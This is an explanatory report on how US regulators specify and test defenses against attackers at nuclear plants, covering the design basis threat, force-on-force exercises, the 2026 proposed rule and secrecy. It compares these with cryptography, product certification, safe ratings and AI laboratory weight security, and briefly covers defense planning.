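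The British equivalent, the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, avoids the misleading word "threat" in its title. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation judges operators' security plans against these assumptions, whose details are secret.

### Enemy states and aircraft

The American DBT excludes some attackers regardless of how likely they are to attack. A 1967 rule, 10 CFR 50.13, relieves reactor owners of any duty to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule arose from concern that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal appeals court upheld it the following year, accepting that designing reactors to withstand every modern weapon was not practicable and that the whole nation shared the risk of such an attack.

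The words "or other person" could cover al-Qaeda, and commenters on the 2007 rule asked why the NRC did not read them that way. The NRC answered that the 1967 rule was mainly about attacks that only foreign armed forces could typically carry out, and that the DBT does not depend on who the attackers are or who sponsors them. On this reading, a plant must be able to stop a small team with rifles even if a foreign government sent it. The industry had similarly argued in 1994 that the 1967 rule excused plants from installing barriers against truck bombs. The NRC rejected that argument too, because building a vehicle barrier is much more practical than defending against a missile.

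The exclusion of aircraft drew the most opposition. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule asked for "beamhenges" or similar barriers. A beamhenge is a shield of steel beams and cables placed around a reactor to break up an incoming airliner. The NRC, which had left air defense to the military and other agencies, rejected the idea because it considered its orders on fires and explosions enough to protect the public.

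The consumer group Public Citizen, the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the State of New York sued the NRC. Public Citizen argued in its brief that the NRC had unlawfully tied public protection to cost by limiting the DBT to what guards could "reasonably" defend against. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), and the arguments on each side are in the opinions of Judges Hall and Thomas.

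Judge Cynthia Hall, writing for the majority, compared an airliner to a missile. She reasoned that guards can fight attackers who arrive in a truck, but only anti-aircraft weapons could stop a plane before it crashed, and no crew would survive the crash to be fought. She found no evidence that the NRC had based the limit on cost. Judge Sidney Thomas accepted that the NRC could use the "reasonable" standard to divide work between private guards and the government, but he dissented on aircraft. The NRC had given an assurance that a crash was unlikely to release dangerous radiation, and he objected that this contradicted every study in the public record, including some the NRC had commissioned.

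The majority's reasoning does not cover attackers who arrive by air and then fight on the ground, since guards could engage them as they would engage people from a truck or boat. The NRC's staff had recommended leaving them out because terrorists had seldom entered fixed sites this way. Jaczko wanted the 2007 rule to allow for such an assault in case intelligence ever showed that it was practical, but his four colleagues approved the rule without that provision.

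### How the NRC settled the 2003 threat

For a 2006 report, congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared drafts of the DBT that the public has never seen and traced how the NRC wrote the version it adopted in April 2003. They found that the process was "generally logical and well defined", but that several elements had changed after the industry commented on a draft in January 2003.

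The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the three elements below.

| Element in the January draft | Industry's objection | What the staff then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was improbable, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a distance | The smaller size that the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
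| Certain weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shields obsolete, and defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropping several, but keeping one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s | Removed two more, including that one |
| An insider who joins in the violence | Defense would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Keeping the insider | Kept the insider, but let plants reduce the likelihood through background checks, drug tests and similar measures |

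The staff had strong intelligence to support including both weapons that the commissioners removed. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removals in their joint decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner classed the weapons as those of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted more study of whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third supported keeping both, and told the auditors that he favored one of them because he thought plants could afford to defend against it. The commissioners also reduced the weight that each attacker could carry.

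The auditors concluded that the process gave the appearance of industry influence, because the same staff analyzed the intelligence and took the industry's comments. They did not conclude that the industry had written the DBT. NRC officials said that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable. The auditors recommended that another office collect the comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can be expected to defend against.

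Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the auditors had documented "inappropriate influence". *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* describes an industry that was allowed to lobby the security staff for lower standards.

In a letter to the auditors, the NRC (2006) denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It said it had consulted the industry before finishing its analysis because it needed to improve security quickly after September 11, and that it had since gone back to finishing a proposal before asking for comments. It also argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment, and that the commissioners had already explained their decisions in their votes.

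The auditors later marked both recommendations as implemented, according to the GAO's web summary of *Nuclear Power Plants*. This seems fair for the first, because the NRC moved the initial review of outside comments to a different branch. The case for the second is weaker, because the 2007 rule the auditors cited only repeats the "reasonable" standard and defends the lack of detailed criteria. In his vote on that rule, Jaczko had complained that the NRC had no public criteria for choosing which attacker abilities to include.

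### The threat or the budget?

By law, the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate for public safety, but it may for measures beyond that level. The NRC says that cost did not define the DBT, but acknowledges that the restricted documents, which list the specific weapons, may reflect the relative costs of different ways of complying. The claim that cost played no part therefore applies most clearly to the public text, which would be the same even if the commissioners had not removed any weapons from the list.

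The changes to the staff's draft are only weak evidence that cost determined the threat. The staff adopted the bomb size the industry wanted, but they also had their own reason to do so, since terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft. They kept the violent insider in the DBT despite the industry's cost estimates. The final DBT was also expensive to meet. By the industry's figures, plants spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements after September 11.

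The commissioners' removal of two weapons is stronger evidence that something other than intelligence shaped the list, and so is a comparison with the Department of Energy's DBT for sabotage at its nuclear sites. Officials at the two agencies used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and on vehicle bombs, but the department's DBT included several weapons that the NRC's left out. The auditors noted that adding these weapons to the NRC's DBT would have forced power plants to take substantial further security measures.

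The evidence is consistent with commissioners starting from the threat and then leaving out of the DBT whatever they think a private company should not have to fight. Cost is one possible reason for leaving something out. Jaczko proposed instead to set the limit at the point where the government would have to encourage private paramilitary forces. Under his test, a defense that was expensive but legal for private guards would still be required. The NRC never adopted his test or any other explicit one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left out a weapon because it was too unlikely, too military or too expensive to defend against.

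A plant may still face attackers it is not required to defeat. For airliners, the NRC could name the agencies responsible for stopping them. For ground attackers stronger than the DBT, it declined to set a boundary between the operator's duty and the government's, saying that doing so was "neither possible nor desirable". It expected the plant's guards to keep fighting, though less effectively, and state and federal forces to help.

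Edward McGaffigan, another commissioner, thought this was enough. Plants averaged about 25 guards per shift, in protected positions behind several layers of barriers, and he judged that attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of winning. He also argued that a group that large would probably be caught while training, so his case rested partly on how likely such an attack was.

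## How does an operator show that it can withstand the specified attacker?

To show that it can stop the attackers in the design basis threat (DBT), a nuclear plant's operator needs better evidence than the judgment of one commissioner, McGaffigan, about who would win a fight. It can calculate whether its guards would reach the attackers in time and beat them, and it can test this with mock attacks.

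### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers break the defense of a site into detection, delay and response. Detection requires a sensor to raise an alarm and a person to confirm that the attack is real. Delay is the time attackers lose to fences, locked doors and walls. Response is the arrival of enough armed guards in positions from which they can fight. Delay is useful only after detection, because a wall that takes ten minutes to cut through doesn't help the guards if nobody knows that attackers are cutting it.

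The probability of interruption is the probability that guards reach the attackers before they have finished. The probability of neutralization is the probability that guards who arrive in time then defeat the attackers, by killing them, capturing them or driving them off. Engineers multiply the two to get system effectiveness:

System effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Suppose attackers cross the fence of a plant whose sensors and alarm staff together notice 90% of intruders. The attackers then need 240 seconds to break into a building and destroy the equipment inside. The guards need 180 seconds from the alarm to get into position, so they arrive in time whenever the alarm works, and the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards win 85% of such fights, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77.

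If the attackers have better breaching tools, the 240 seconds fall to 150. The guards still take 180 seconds, so they arrive 30 seconds after the damage is done. The probability of interruption is then zero, and so is effectiveness, even though the sensors work as well as before and the guards shoot as accurately.

| Situation | Detection | Delay after detection | Response time | Neutralization | Effectiveness |
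|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 0.9 | 240 s | 180 s | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Better tools | 0.9 | 150 s | 180 s | 0.85 | 0 |
| Better tools, better sensors | 0.99 | 150 s | 180 s | 0.85 | 0 |
| Better tools, guards posted closer | 0.9 | 150 s | 120 s | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Better tools, an extra barrier | 0.9 | 210 s | 180 s | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Spending money on fence sensors would be wasteful against the better tools, so the operator should move its guards or add a barrier instead.

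An additional sensor further in helps only if enough delay remains beyond it. With the original tools, attackers at a door 40 seconds past the fence still need 200 seconds, so an alarm there is early enough. If a second sensor on that door catches 80% of the intruders whom the first one missed, the probability of interruption rises to 0.98 and effectiveness to 0.83. The same sensor on an inner door, with only 120 seconds of work left, would add nothing. Engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last place where an alarm still gives the guards time to arrive.

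Effectiveness falls from 0.77 to zero partly because the calculation treats the delay and response times as exact, when in practice both vary. If each instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, the guards arrive first about 75% of the time against the original tools and 33% of the time against the better ones, and effectiveness falls from 0.57 to 0.26. Treating the times as exact therefore exaggerates the drop and also overstates the plant's protection against the attackers it was built to stop.

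All these figures assume that the specified attackers do attack. Subtracting effectiveness from one gives the conditional probability that they succeed, which is about 0.23 for the original attackers and does not depend on how likely an attack is.

An operator can get most of the inputs by testing. It can time people cutting through a sample door, or send staff to crawl past the sensors at night. The probability of neutralization is harder to measure because it depends on how a gunfight would go, and a mock attack is the closest test an operator can run.

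### Target sets and mock attacks

Guards have to save at least one item in each of a plant's many target sets, not everything in the plant. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can cool a reactor, the two pumps together form a target set, and the guards have to save only one of them.

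The NRC holds a force-on-force inspection every three years at each power plant and at the two Category I fuel facilities. Its inspectors first walk the site and run through attacks on a model of it. Then, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at the site's weak points. In the exercise, a mock attack force tries to reach a target set and simulate its destruction. One squad of the plant's guards fights back while another continues to guard the plant. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides carry weapons that fire only blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits.

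The NRC's first program of this kind began in 1991 and tested each plant only about once every eight years. By the late 1990s, its inspectors had found significant weaknesses at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though operators had known the dates months in advance. These weaknesses meant that a real attack could have damaged the reactor core.

| Period | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to the late 1990s | 57 plants | Significant weaknesses at 27 |
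| 2004 to 2010 | 136 inspections, typically of three mock attacks each | Attackers destroyed 10 complete target sets |
| 2018 to 2025 | Yearly totals of failed exercises | 8 ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year |
| 2025 alone | 33 exercises in 18 inspections | 30 effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective |

In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy part of the target set before the guards stop them. In an ineffective one, the plant fails to carry out its protective strategy as its approved plans require. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of very low security significance, which requires no further NRC action once the plant has corrected the problem.

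Plants almost certainly improved after the 1990s. Earlier inspections found serious weaknesses at 47% of plants. Between 2004 and 2010, attackers destroyed a whole target set in only about 7% of inspections, even if each of the ten lost sets came from a different inspection. The NRC had also made the DBT harder in 2003. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because an inspector could find a significant weakness without the attackers destroying a whole target set.

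The record of mock attacks is better evidence about the average plant than about any particular one, because each plant now faces only two every three years. Guards who would lose one attack in four would still win both exercises 56% of the time, and their plant would then look as well protected as one that never loses.

The guards also know that a mock attack will come within a window of several hours, though not what form it will take, whereas an attacker willing to wait can choose which night to strike. Nobody can safely set off real explosives next to a working reactor, so the referees have to decide how long a simulated charge would take to open a wall. The mock attackers have only the abilities in the DBT, so defeating them doesn't show how the plant would do against anyone stronger.

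The independence of the mock attackers has been another problem. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a company that guarded many of the plants, to manage the mock attack team. Congressional auditors questioned whether such a team could be independent, and pointed out that the Department of Energy had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier exercises. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to deal with conflicts of interest, and the NRC does not let guards take part in mock attacks on their own plants.

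The mock attacks test guards against armed raiders. Other inspectors check the plants' defenses against hackers, and in 2025 they made 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programs mature.

The NRC is now handing much of the testing to the plants. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a program that will use about half the previous inspection resources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Plants will do more of the writing of attack scenarios, which the NRC will still review and approve. After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises and instead watch one that the plant conducts. A plant can learn a lot from an exercise it designs, but it has a reason to avoid scenarios it expects to lose. The NRC will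 also get less evidence from watching one such exercise than it now gets from running two of its own.

### The break-in at Y-12

The accusation of cheating concerned the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and stores much of its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in 2004 that guards there had seen the scenarios shortly before a mock attack in 2003. The guards' employer, by then renamed WSI, was still guarding Y-12 in 2012.

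Before dawn on July 28 of that year, three peace activists cut through the site's fences with bolt cutters and walked up to the building that held the uranium. One was Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and the others were men of 63 and 57. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood they had brought in bottles, hit it with hammers, and were waiting when a guard drove up. Y-12 had armed guards, armored vehicles and layers of sensors because the department expected the site to hold off well-trained attackers with military weapons.

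The sensors set off alarms as the three came through the fences. But the inspector general found that guards were used to false alarms, that a camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for months, and that guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. Detection failed because nobody correctly judged what the sensors had picked up. Suppose sensors catch 95% of intruders but staff take only one alarm in five seriously. The probability of detection is then 0.19, and if guards always arrive in time and win 85% of their fights, the system's effectiveness is 0.16.

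Walls and guns that can stop commandos can also stop weaker attackers, but guards who respond well to commandos in an exercise may still miss a weaker intruder. In an exercise the guards know that an attack is coming within hours, so they take the alarms seriously. The exercise can't show how they treat the hundredth false alarm on an ordinary night. The activists never got inside the building, and armed attackers might also have failed to get through its walls, but they would have passed the same broken camera and gained the same head start.

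### The rule proposed in June 2026

The current American rule combines the DBT with detailed instructions on how to meet it, such as how brightly to light the grounds and how many armed responders to keep ready. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to remove many of these instructions and let operators decide how to stop the same attackers. The changes with the most bearing on the guards are these:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
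|---|---|---|
| Required confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number that the plant chooses and justifies |
| What the guards must prevent | Serious core damage or sabotage of spent fuel | A radiation release above set dose limits |
| Help from police | Supports the plant's own guards | May replace them partly, or wholly if the commissioners approve in advance |
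| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in the plant's own force-on-force exercises | Once a year | Once every three years |

The first change may matter little. The commissioners have treated the two phrases as equivalent since 2016, when they also decided that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase sets a number, so an operator cannot use either one to calculate whether an effectiveness of 0.77 is enough.

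The minimum of ten responders dates from 2009. The earlier rule called for nominally ten guards and allowed as few as five. Critics used to complain that ten was too few, and the industry replied that each plant employed about 75 guards across all shifts. Most existing plants therefore already exceed the minimum, and if it were dropped they would still have to show that a smaller force could defeat the DBT attackers. Dropping the minimum would matter more for small new reactors, whose owners hope to run them with few staff.

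Under the proposal, the guards' task would depend on achievable target sets. A target set would count as achievable only if the DBT attackers could destroy it and nobody could make up for the damage after the attackers were defeated in time to prevent a release above the dose limits. For example, if a reactor's fuel would take ten hours to overheat after its pumps failed, police could retake the site in two hours, and staff could then connect a spare pump in three, losing the pumps would not count as a defeat. The delay in the earlier calculation would run until the release became unavoidable instead of until the pumps broke, so it would grow from minutes to hours.

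Owners would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if attackers could not achieve any target set, even if guards and staff did not intervene. If preventing this depended on guards, police or repairs, the owner could limit the security program to making sure that these would be available when needed. All other owners would keep a full program. Existing plants could also keep their present arrangements, which would already comply.

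The NRC (2026) is acting under a May 2025 executive order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens and make its security rules "responsive to credible risks". It argues that the rule should require detection rather than a level of lighting, because modern cameras and sensors can detect intruders better than a person looking across a floodlit strip of ground. It defends the cut in drills by saying that the plants' training programs are mature and have consistently kept guards competent. In the announcement of the proposal (NRC, 2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

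Almost all of the estimated savings, $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, would go to the industry. The estimate also includes changes unrelated to guards, such as drug testing and paperwork. It comes to $45 million to $52 million a year, or a little under $1 million for each plant site if spread evenly. Keeping ten armed posts staffed day and night takes 40 to 50 people and would cost several times that, so the NRC doesn't appear to expect many plants to eliminate their armed responders.

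The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, thinks they would. In its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the proposal is clearly meant to let owners save money on security staff. He also links the proposal to the NRC's recent abolition of the security office the agency had set up after September 11. His evidence for this motive is weak, though the agency does present lower costs as a main benefit.

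Lyman objects that, under the dose limits, guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that badly damaged a reactor and released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The main limit is 25 rem for a person who stays at the site boundary for two hours, while the maximum possible dose at the Three Mile Island boundary was less than 0.1 rem. The NRC says that existing plants would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true, but the goal would not require them to continue. An attack could therefore wreck a reactor and cause a good deal of fear without counting as a security failure.

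He also argues that police would arrive late because they have other duties, and that they lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. He is plainly right about a reactor where attackers need only four minutes, since no police force outside the fence could respond that quickly, and the operator's own analysis ought to show it. His argument is weaker for a design that stays safe for many hours after an attack, and the NRC expects that the designs qualifying for the alternatives would mostly be unlike today's reactors. Even for those designs, the calculation depends on police being able to defeat the attackers, which an operator cannot assume without practicing with the police.

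UCS welcomed one part of the proposal, tighter protection against theft of a more highly enriched fuel that many planned small reactors would use. Terrorists might be able to turn this fuel into a bomb.

Replacing instructions with a required result makes sense only if the result can be checked. An inspector can count responders when a rule requires ten, but a plant that is allowed to have six must show that six are enough, and the best evidence for that is a realistic mock attack. The NRC is giving plants this freedom while cutting its own mock attacks and the guards' practice, so it will rely more on the plants' calculations while collecting less evidence about whether they are right.

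The rule is not final. Public comments closed on July 27, 2026. In February, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave November 23 as the final rule's publication date, but by September the date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, plants must still provide high assurance and keep at least ten armed responders.

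## Should the description of the attacker be secret?

The team that stages a mock attack on a nuclear plant has to know how many attackers and which weapons the design basis threat (DBT) allows. The plant's security managers need the same details to prepare. People who live next to the plant can't get these details because the US government publishes only a general description of the attacker.

### Who may read what

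| Document | What it describes | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The kinds of attack a plant must stop | Anyone |
| The NRC's adversary characteristics documents and related guides | Details such as specific weapons and ammunition | People with approved access who need the contents for their work |
| Department of Energy order, controlled version | The DBT for sites such as nuclear weapons plants | People who need it for government work |
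| Department of Energy order, classified version | The same DBT, with its secret details | US citizens with the right clearance and a need to know |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's restricted documents contain classified material or safeguards information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. While revising the DBT rule between 2005 and 2007, the commission showed drafts to plant operators, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the states of New Jersey and Illinois.

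The Department of Energy is more secretive about its own sites. Its *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2020) was classified and closed to foreign nationals. Its *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024) has a classified version and a controlled unclassified one, and the department keeps both off its public website. Outsiders can learn only an outline at most. Hojnacke (2021), in *Office of Security Policy Update*, told a meeting of the department's contractors that the 2020 order reflected the latest intelligence and clarified the goals of attackers for certain classes of assets. The department's public *Safeguards and Security Planning* lets a site ask for an exemption from security requirements, but only the restricted order explains who has the authority to accept the resulting risk.

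Power plants must currently keep safeguards information on computers with no network connection. In its June 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would let staff view it over a network and discuss it by phone, using any encryption that meets a published federal standard. The agency argues that the present limits are too strict for unclassified information and for a DBT that focuses on attackers who don't work for a state. But in 2007 it said the DBT does not depend on who sponsors the attackers. A foreign intelligence service could steal the details and pass them to a small armed group of the kind the guards are supposed to stop.

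### What secrecy gains

In its November 2005 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that publishing details of the hypothetical attackers' numbers, weapons, ammunition, vehicles and bomb sizes could substantially help someone plan an attack. Attackers who knew these details could prepare just enough to exceed them.

Suppose a plant's guards always stop up to six attackers and always lose to seven or more, and each person in the plot has a separate 10% chance of giving it away to the police. Attackers who know the limit bring seven people, and their chance of arriving undiscovered and winning is 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). If the limit is secret and the attackers think it is equally likely to be four, six, eight or ten, they do best to bring eleven. Their chance then falls to 31%, because any of the four extra people could give the plot away.

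The benefit of secrecy depends on how many attackers the guards can stop. If they could stop ten, a group that knew this would need to bring eleven. Keeping the figure from a group that could not raise eleven would gain nothing, and publishing it might persuade the group to give up. A regulator with a demanding DBT therefore loses less by publishing it.

Attackers can also estimate the strength of the guard force without seeing the DBT. The NRC itself published Commissioner McGaffigan's figure of 25 guards per shift, and someone watching the gate could count the guards as they arrive. The list of weapons is easier to keep secret, because nobody can tell from outside the fence which bullets the guards' shields will stop.

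### The dispute over the 2007 rule

The NRC accepted in 2005 that people had a vital stake in the security of nuclear plants and a right to comment meaningfully on its rules. It tried to satisfy both by publishing about as much detail as its old rule had.

Critics called the result a secret rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally must publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. Commenters argued that the technical basis for this rule was in the restricted documents, which the NRC had shared with the industry but not with the public, and that the agency could later change the details without telling anyone. The industry wanted a say in those changes too, and asked the NRC to make the restricted documents formally part of the rule.

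The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the published rule contained every legal requirement and that the restricted documents were only guidance. It said it had shared them with the industry because plants needed them to plan their defenses, and that making them part of the rule might force it to release them. It added that anyone could still tell the agency how many attackers and what weapons plants should prepare for.

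The voting record of the NRC commissioners contains a draft of this reply. In the draft, the staff wrote that the agency had also wanted comments on the restricted documents, and that extending the public comment period while sharing those documents had "admittedly caused some confusion". The final version leaves out both statements.

The NRC answered the legal complaint better than the practical one. Several commenters asked for a DBT with up to two dozen attackers without knowing whether the real number was five or twenty-five. The NRC replied that it partially agreed and would take no additional action, so the commenters still couldn't tell how far their number was from the agency's.

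Outside review did improve the public part of the description. The proposed rule described attackers who could operate "as one or more teams", and commenters pointed out that a plant might read this as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC staff rejected the criticism and kept the phrase in their draft of the final rule. In the published rule, the NRC replaced the phrase with the present list of group and individual attacks, though it still did not concede that the phrase was ambiguous. It also added an explicit mention of cyberattack after a commenter asked for more attention to hackers.

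Members of the public could not correct the restricted documents in the same way. They learned that the commissioners had removed two weapons from the 2003 DBT only because congressional auditors had compared the drafts. Outsiders with security clearances can therefore find questionable decisions without revealing the details to attackers, although in this case the auditors' report came out almost three years after the decision. Public criteria for choosing weapons, which Commissioner Jaczko requested, would have been another easy way to allow some scrutiny, since they need not reveal which weapons the NRC chose.

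One commenter wanted a yearly report card on how each plant performed in mock attacks. The NRC agreed only in part. It cited the yearly summary that Congress had already required, and kept the detailed results restricted because they could help attackers plan.

Secrecy also limits the debate over the 2026 proposal. UCS objects to the new radiation limits and the greater reliance on police, both of which are in the published text, but it cannot argue about whether the DBT assumes enough attackers because it doesn't know the number.

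### Fields that publish the attacker

Cryptographers publish their description of the attacker as a matter of principle. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Modern cryptographers describe the attacker as a player in a game. The attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages, and then submits two messages of equal length. The defender tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker has to say which message it was. The cipher passes if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power and number of requests can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time. Anyone can test the cipher by looking for a method that does better within those limits.

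Publication also lets outsiders show that a standard is too low. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which had about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. Anyone could check the arithmetic because the key length was public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The government did not withdraw the standard until 2005, so publishing a weak standard doesn't guarantee that anyone will strengthen it quickly.

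The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A licensed laboratory looks for weaknesses in a product and tries to exploit them. It then scores each attack by adding up points for what the attacker needed, and the total is called the attack potential.

| What the attacker needs | Range of points | Example attack | Points |
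|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Skill | 0 (layperson) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Public information | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made types) | Specialized | 4 |
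| Total | | | 15 |

An attack that scores 10 to 13 requires an attacker with "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", and 20 to 24 "high". The attack in the table scores 15, so a product could still earn a certificate for resisting enhanced-basic attackers, but not for resisting moderate ones. Buyers can compare certificates because every laboratory starts from the same method.

An attack scores higher if it requires secret information about the product's design. If the example attack required sensitive design documents, which only certain teams at the manufacturer may see, it would score 7 points higher, at 22, and the product would pass against moderate attackers. If those documents leaked, the score would fall back to 15 and the product would fail.

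Safe makers also rely on a published description of the attacker. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by which tools they resist and for how long. A TL-15 safe must resist common hand tools, drills and portable power tools for 15 minutes. It fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it in that time. TL-30 extends the time to 30 minutes and adds cutting wheels and power saws, and TRTL-30 adds torches. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings before they start. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so a burglar who stops to change drill bits needs longer than the rated time. An insurer can use the rating to decide how much of a jeweler's stock to cover without testing the safe.

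### When publication is cheap

A burglar who sees "TL-30" on a safe learns that a torch might be worth bringing, just as raiders would learn from a published DBT how many people to bring. The owner can accept this because the safe only has to hold out until someone responds to the alarm. The label also describes a single safe, whereas the same DBT applies to every American nuclear power plant, so a leak would help raiders against all of them.

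Cryptographers risk little by publishing a description of the attacker they plan for, because they can set the standard far beyond what any attacker could manage by trying keys. Diffie and Hellman's machine would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, so an attacker who knows the key length still cannot gather just enough computing power to beat it. Each extra bit adds almost no work for the defender and doubles the attacker's. A plant, by contrast, must hire several people to staff one extra armed post, and the raiders may be able to answer with one recruit. Long keys do not protect a cipher against a mathematical shortcut, but publishing the cipher gives researchers a chance to find the shortcut before people depend on it.

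Secrets are also easier to replace in cryptography. Users whose key leaks can make another within seconds, whereas a plant whose DBT leaked might need months to hire and train more guards. A plant can quickly change some of its secrets, such as patrol times and the positions its guards will take. If it followed Kerckhoffs, it would assume that attackers know the size of its guard force and would rely on keeping the details it can change quickly secret. This is a good test of a plan, but a plant may need more guards to pass it. The NRC therefore has a reasonable case for hiding the attackers' numbers and weapons as long as plants depend on guard forces of fixed size, but a much weaker case for not publishing criteria.

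### Secrecy at AI laboratories

RAND has published its classes of attackers who might steal an AI laboratory's model weights, so anyone can argue that a laboratory is preparing for too weak an attacker. But laboratories withhold much of the evidence about whether their defenses would stop that attacker, such as the detailed results of practice break-ins. This is largely the reverse of the arrangement at nuclear plants, where the public knows less about the attacker but federal inspectors check the defenses and publish a summary of the results.

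A laboratory can name the class of attacker it prepares for with little risk, because the classes are too broad for a thief to work out exactly what to bring. It can also publish how it encrypts stored weights, since good encryption should hold against someone who knows the method. Safeguards that depend on employees are more like a guard force, because knowing the details helps a thief get past them. For example, a thief who knew that two people must approve any copying of the weights would know how many to bribe. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief even more, and the NRC restricts the results of mock attacks for a similar reason.

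Laboratories could keep such details secret and still let outsiders check their claims by giving independent testers full access and publishing the testers' verdict, as happens with safes and smart cards. Without such testing, customers and governments have to trust the laboratory's claim that its defenses would stop the class of attacker it names.

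## Why did US defense planners adopt capabilities-based planning, and why did they retreat from it?

A design basis threat (DBT) sets one level of attacker for every American nuclear power plant. For most of the Cold War, US defense planners also prepared mainly for one opponent, the Soviet Union. In 2001 they announced a switch to capabilities-based planning, but within a decade they had begun returning to named opponents.

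Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, became the best-known advocate of capabilities-based planning. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) traces the earlier method to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Planners using it took the most demanding enemy they could foresee, wrote one or two detailed scenarios for a war against it, and bought the forces needed to win. Each scenario specified the enemy's units, the days of warning, and the dates on which each side would mobilize and fight. *A Guide to Capability-Based Planning (CBP)* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) points out the unwritten assumption that a force able to meet a few well-understood threats will also cope with lesser ones.

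Davis calls the method a trick that worked while the Soviet Union lasted. The Soviets could challenge the United States in the air, on land, at sea and in space, so forces built to fight them could also do many other things.

### Two regional wars

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, US defense planners lost the threat they had used to judge what forces they needed. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of what the armed forces were now for. Aspin (1993) decided in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* that the United States and its allies should be able to win two major regional conflicts at nearly the same time. He wanted to keep a second aggressor from taking advantage while American forces were busy with the first, and to have a margin in case a future enemy proved stronger than expected.

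Budget cuts also influenced the choice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Aspin and Clinton had announced deep spending cuts before anyone worked out how the cuts would affect the forces. When the first analysis produced a force too large for the budget, Aspin's staff proposed winning one war while only holding off the enemy in the other. After critics attacked that plan, Aspin adopted the two-war goal, but with much smaller forces than the previous administration had wanted. The magazine belongs to an association that lobbies for the Air Force, so it had a reason to stress the gap between the goal and the budget.

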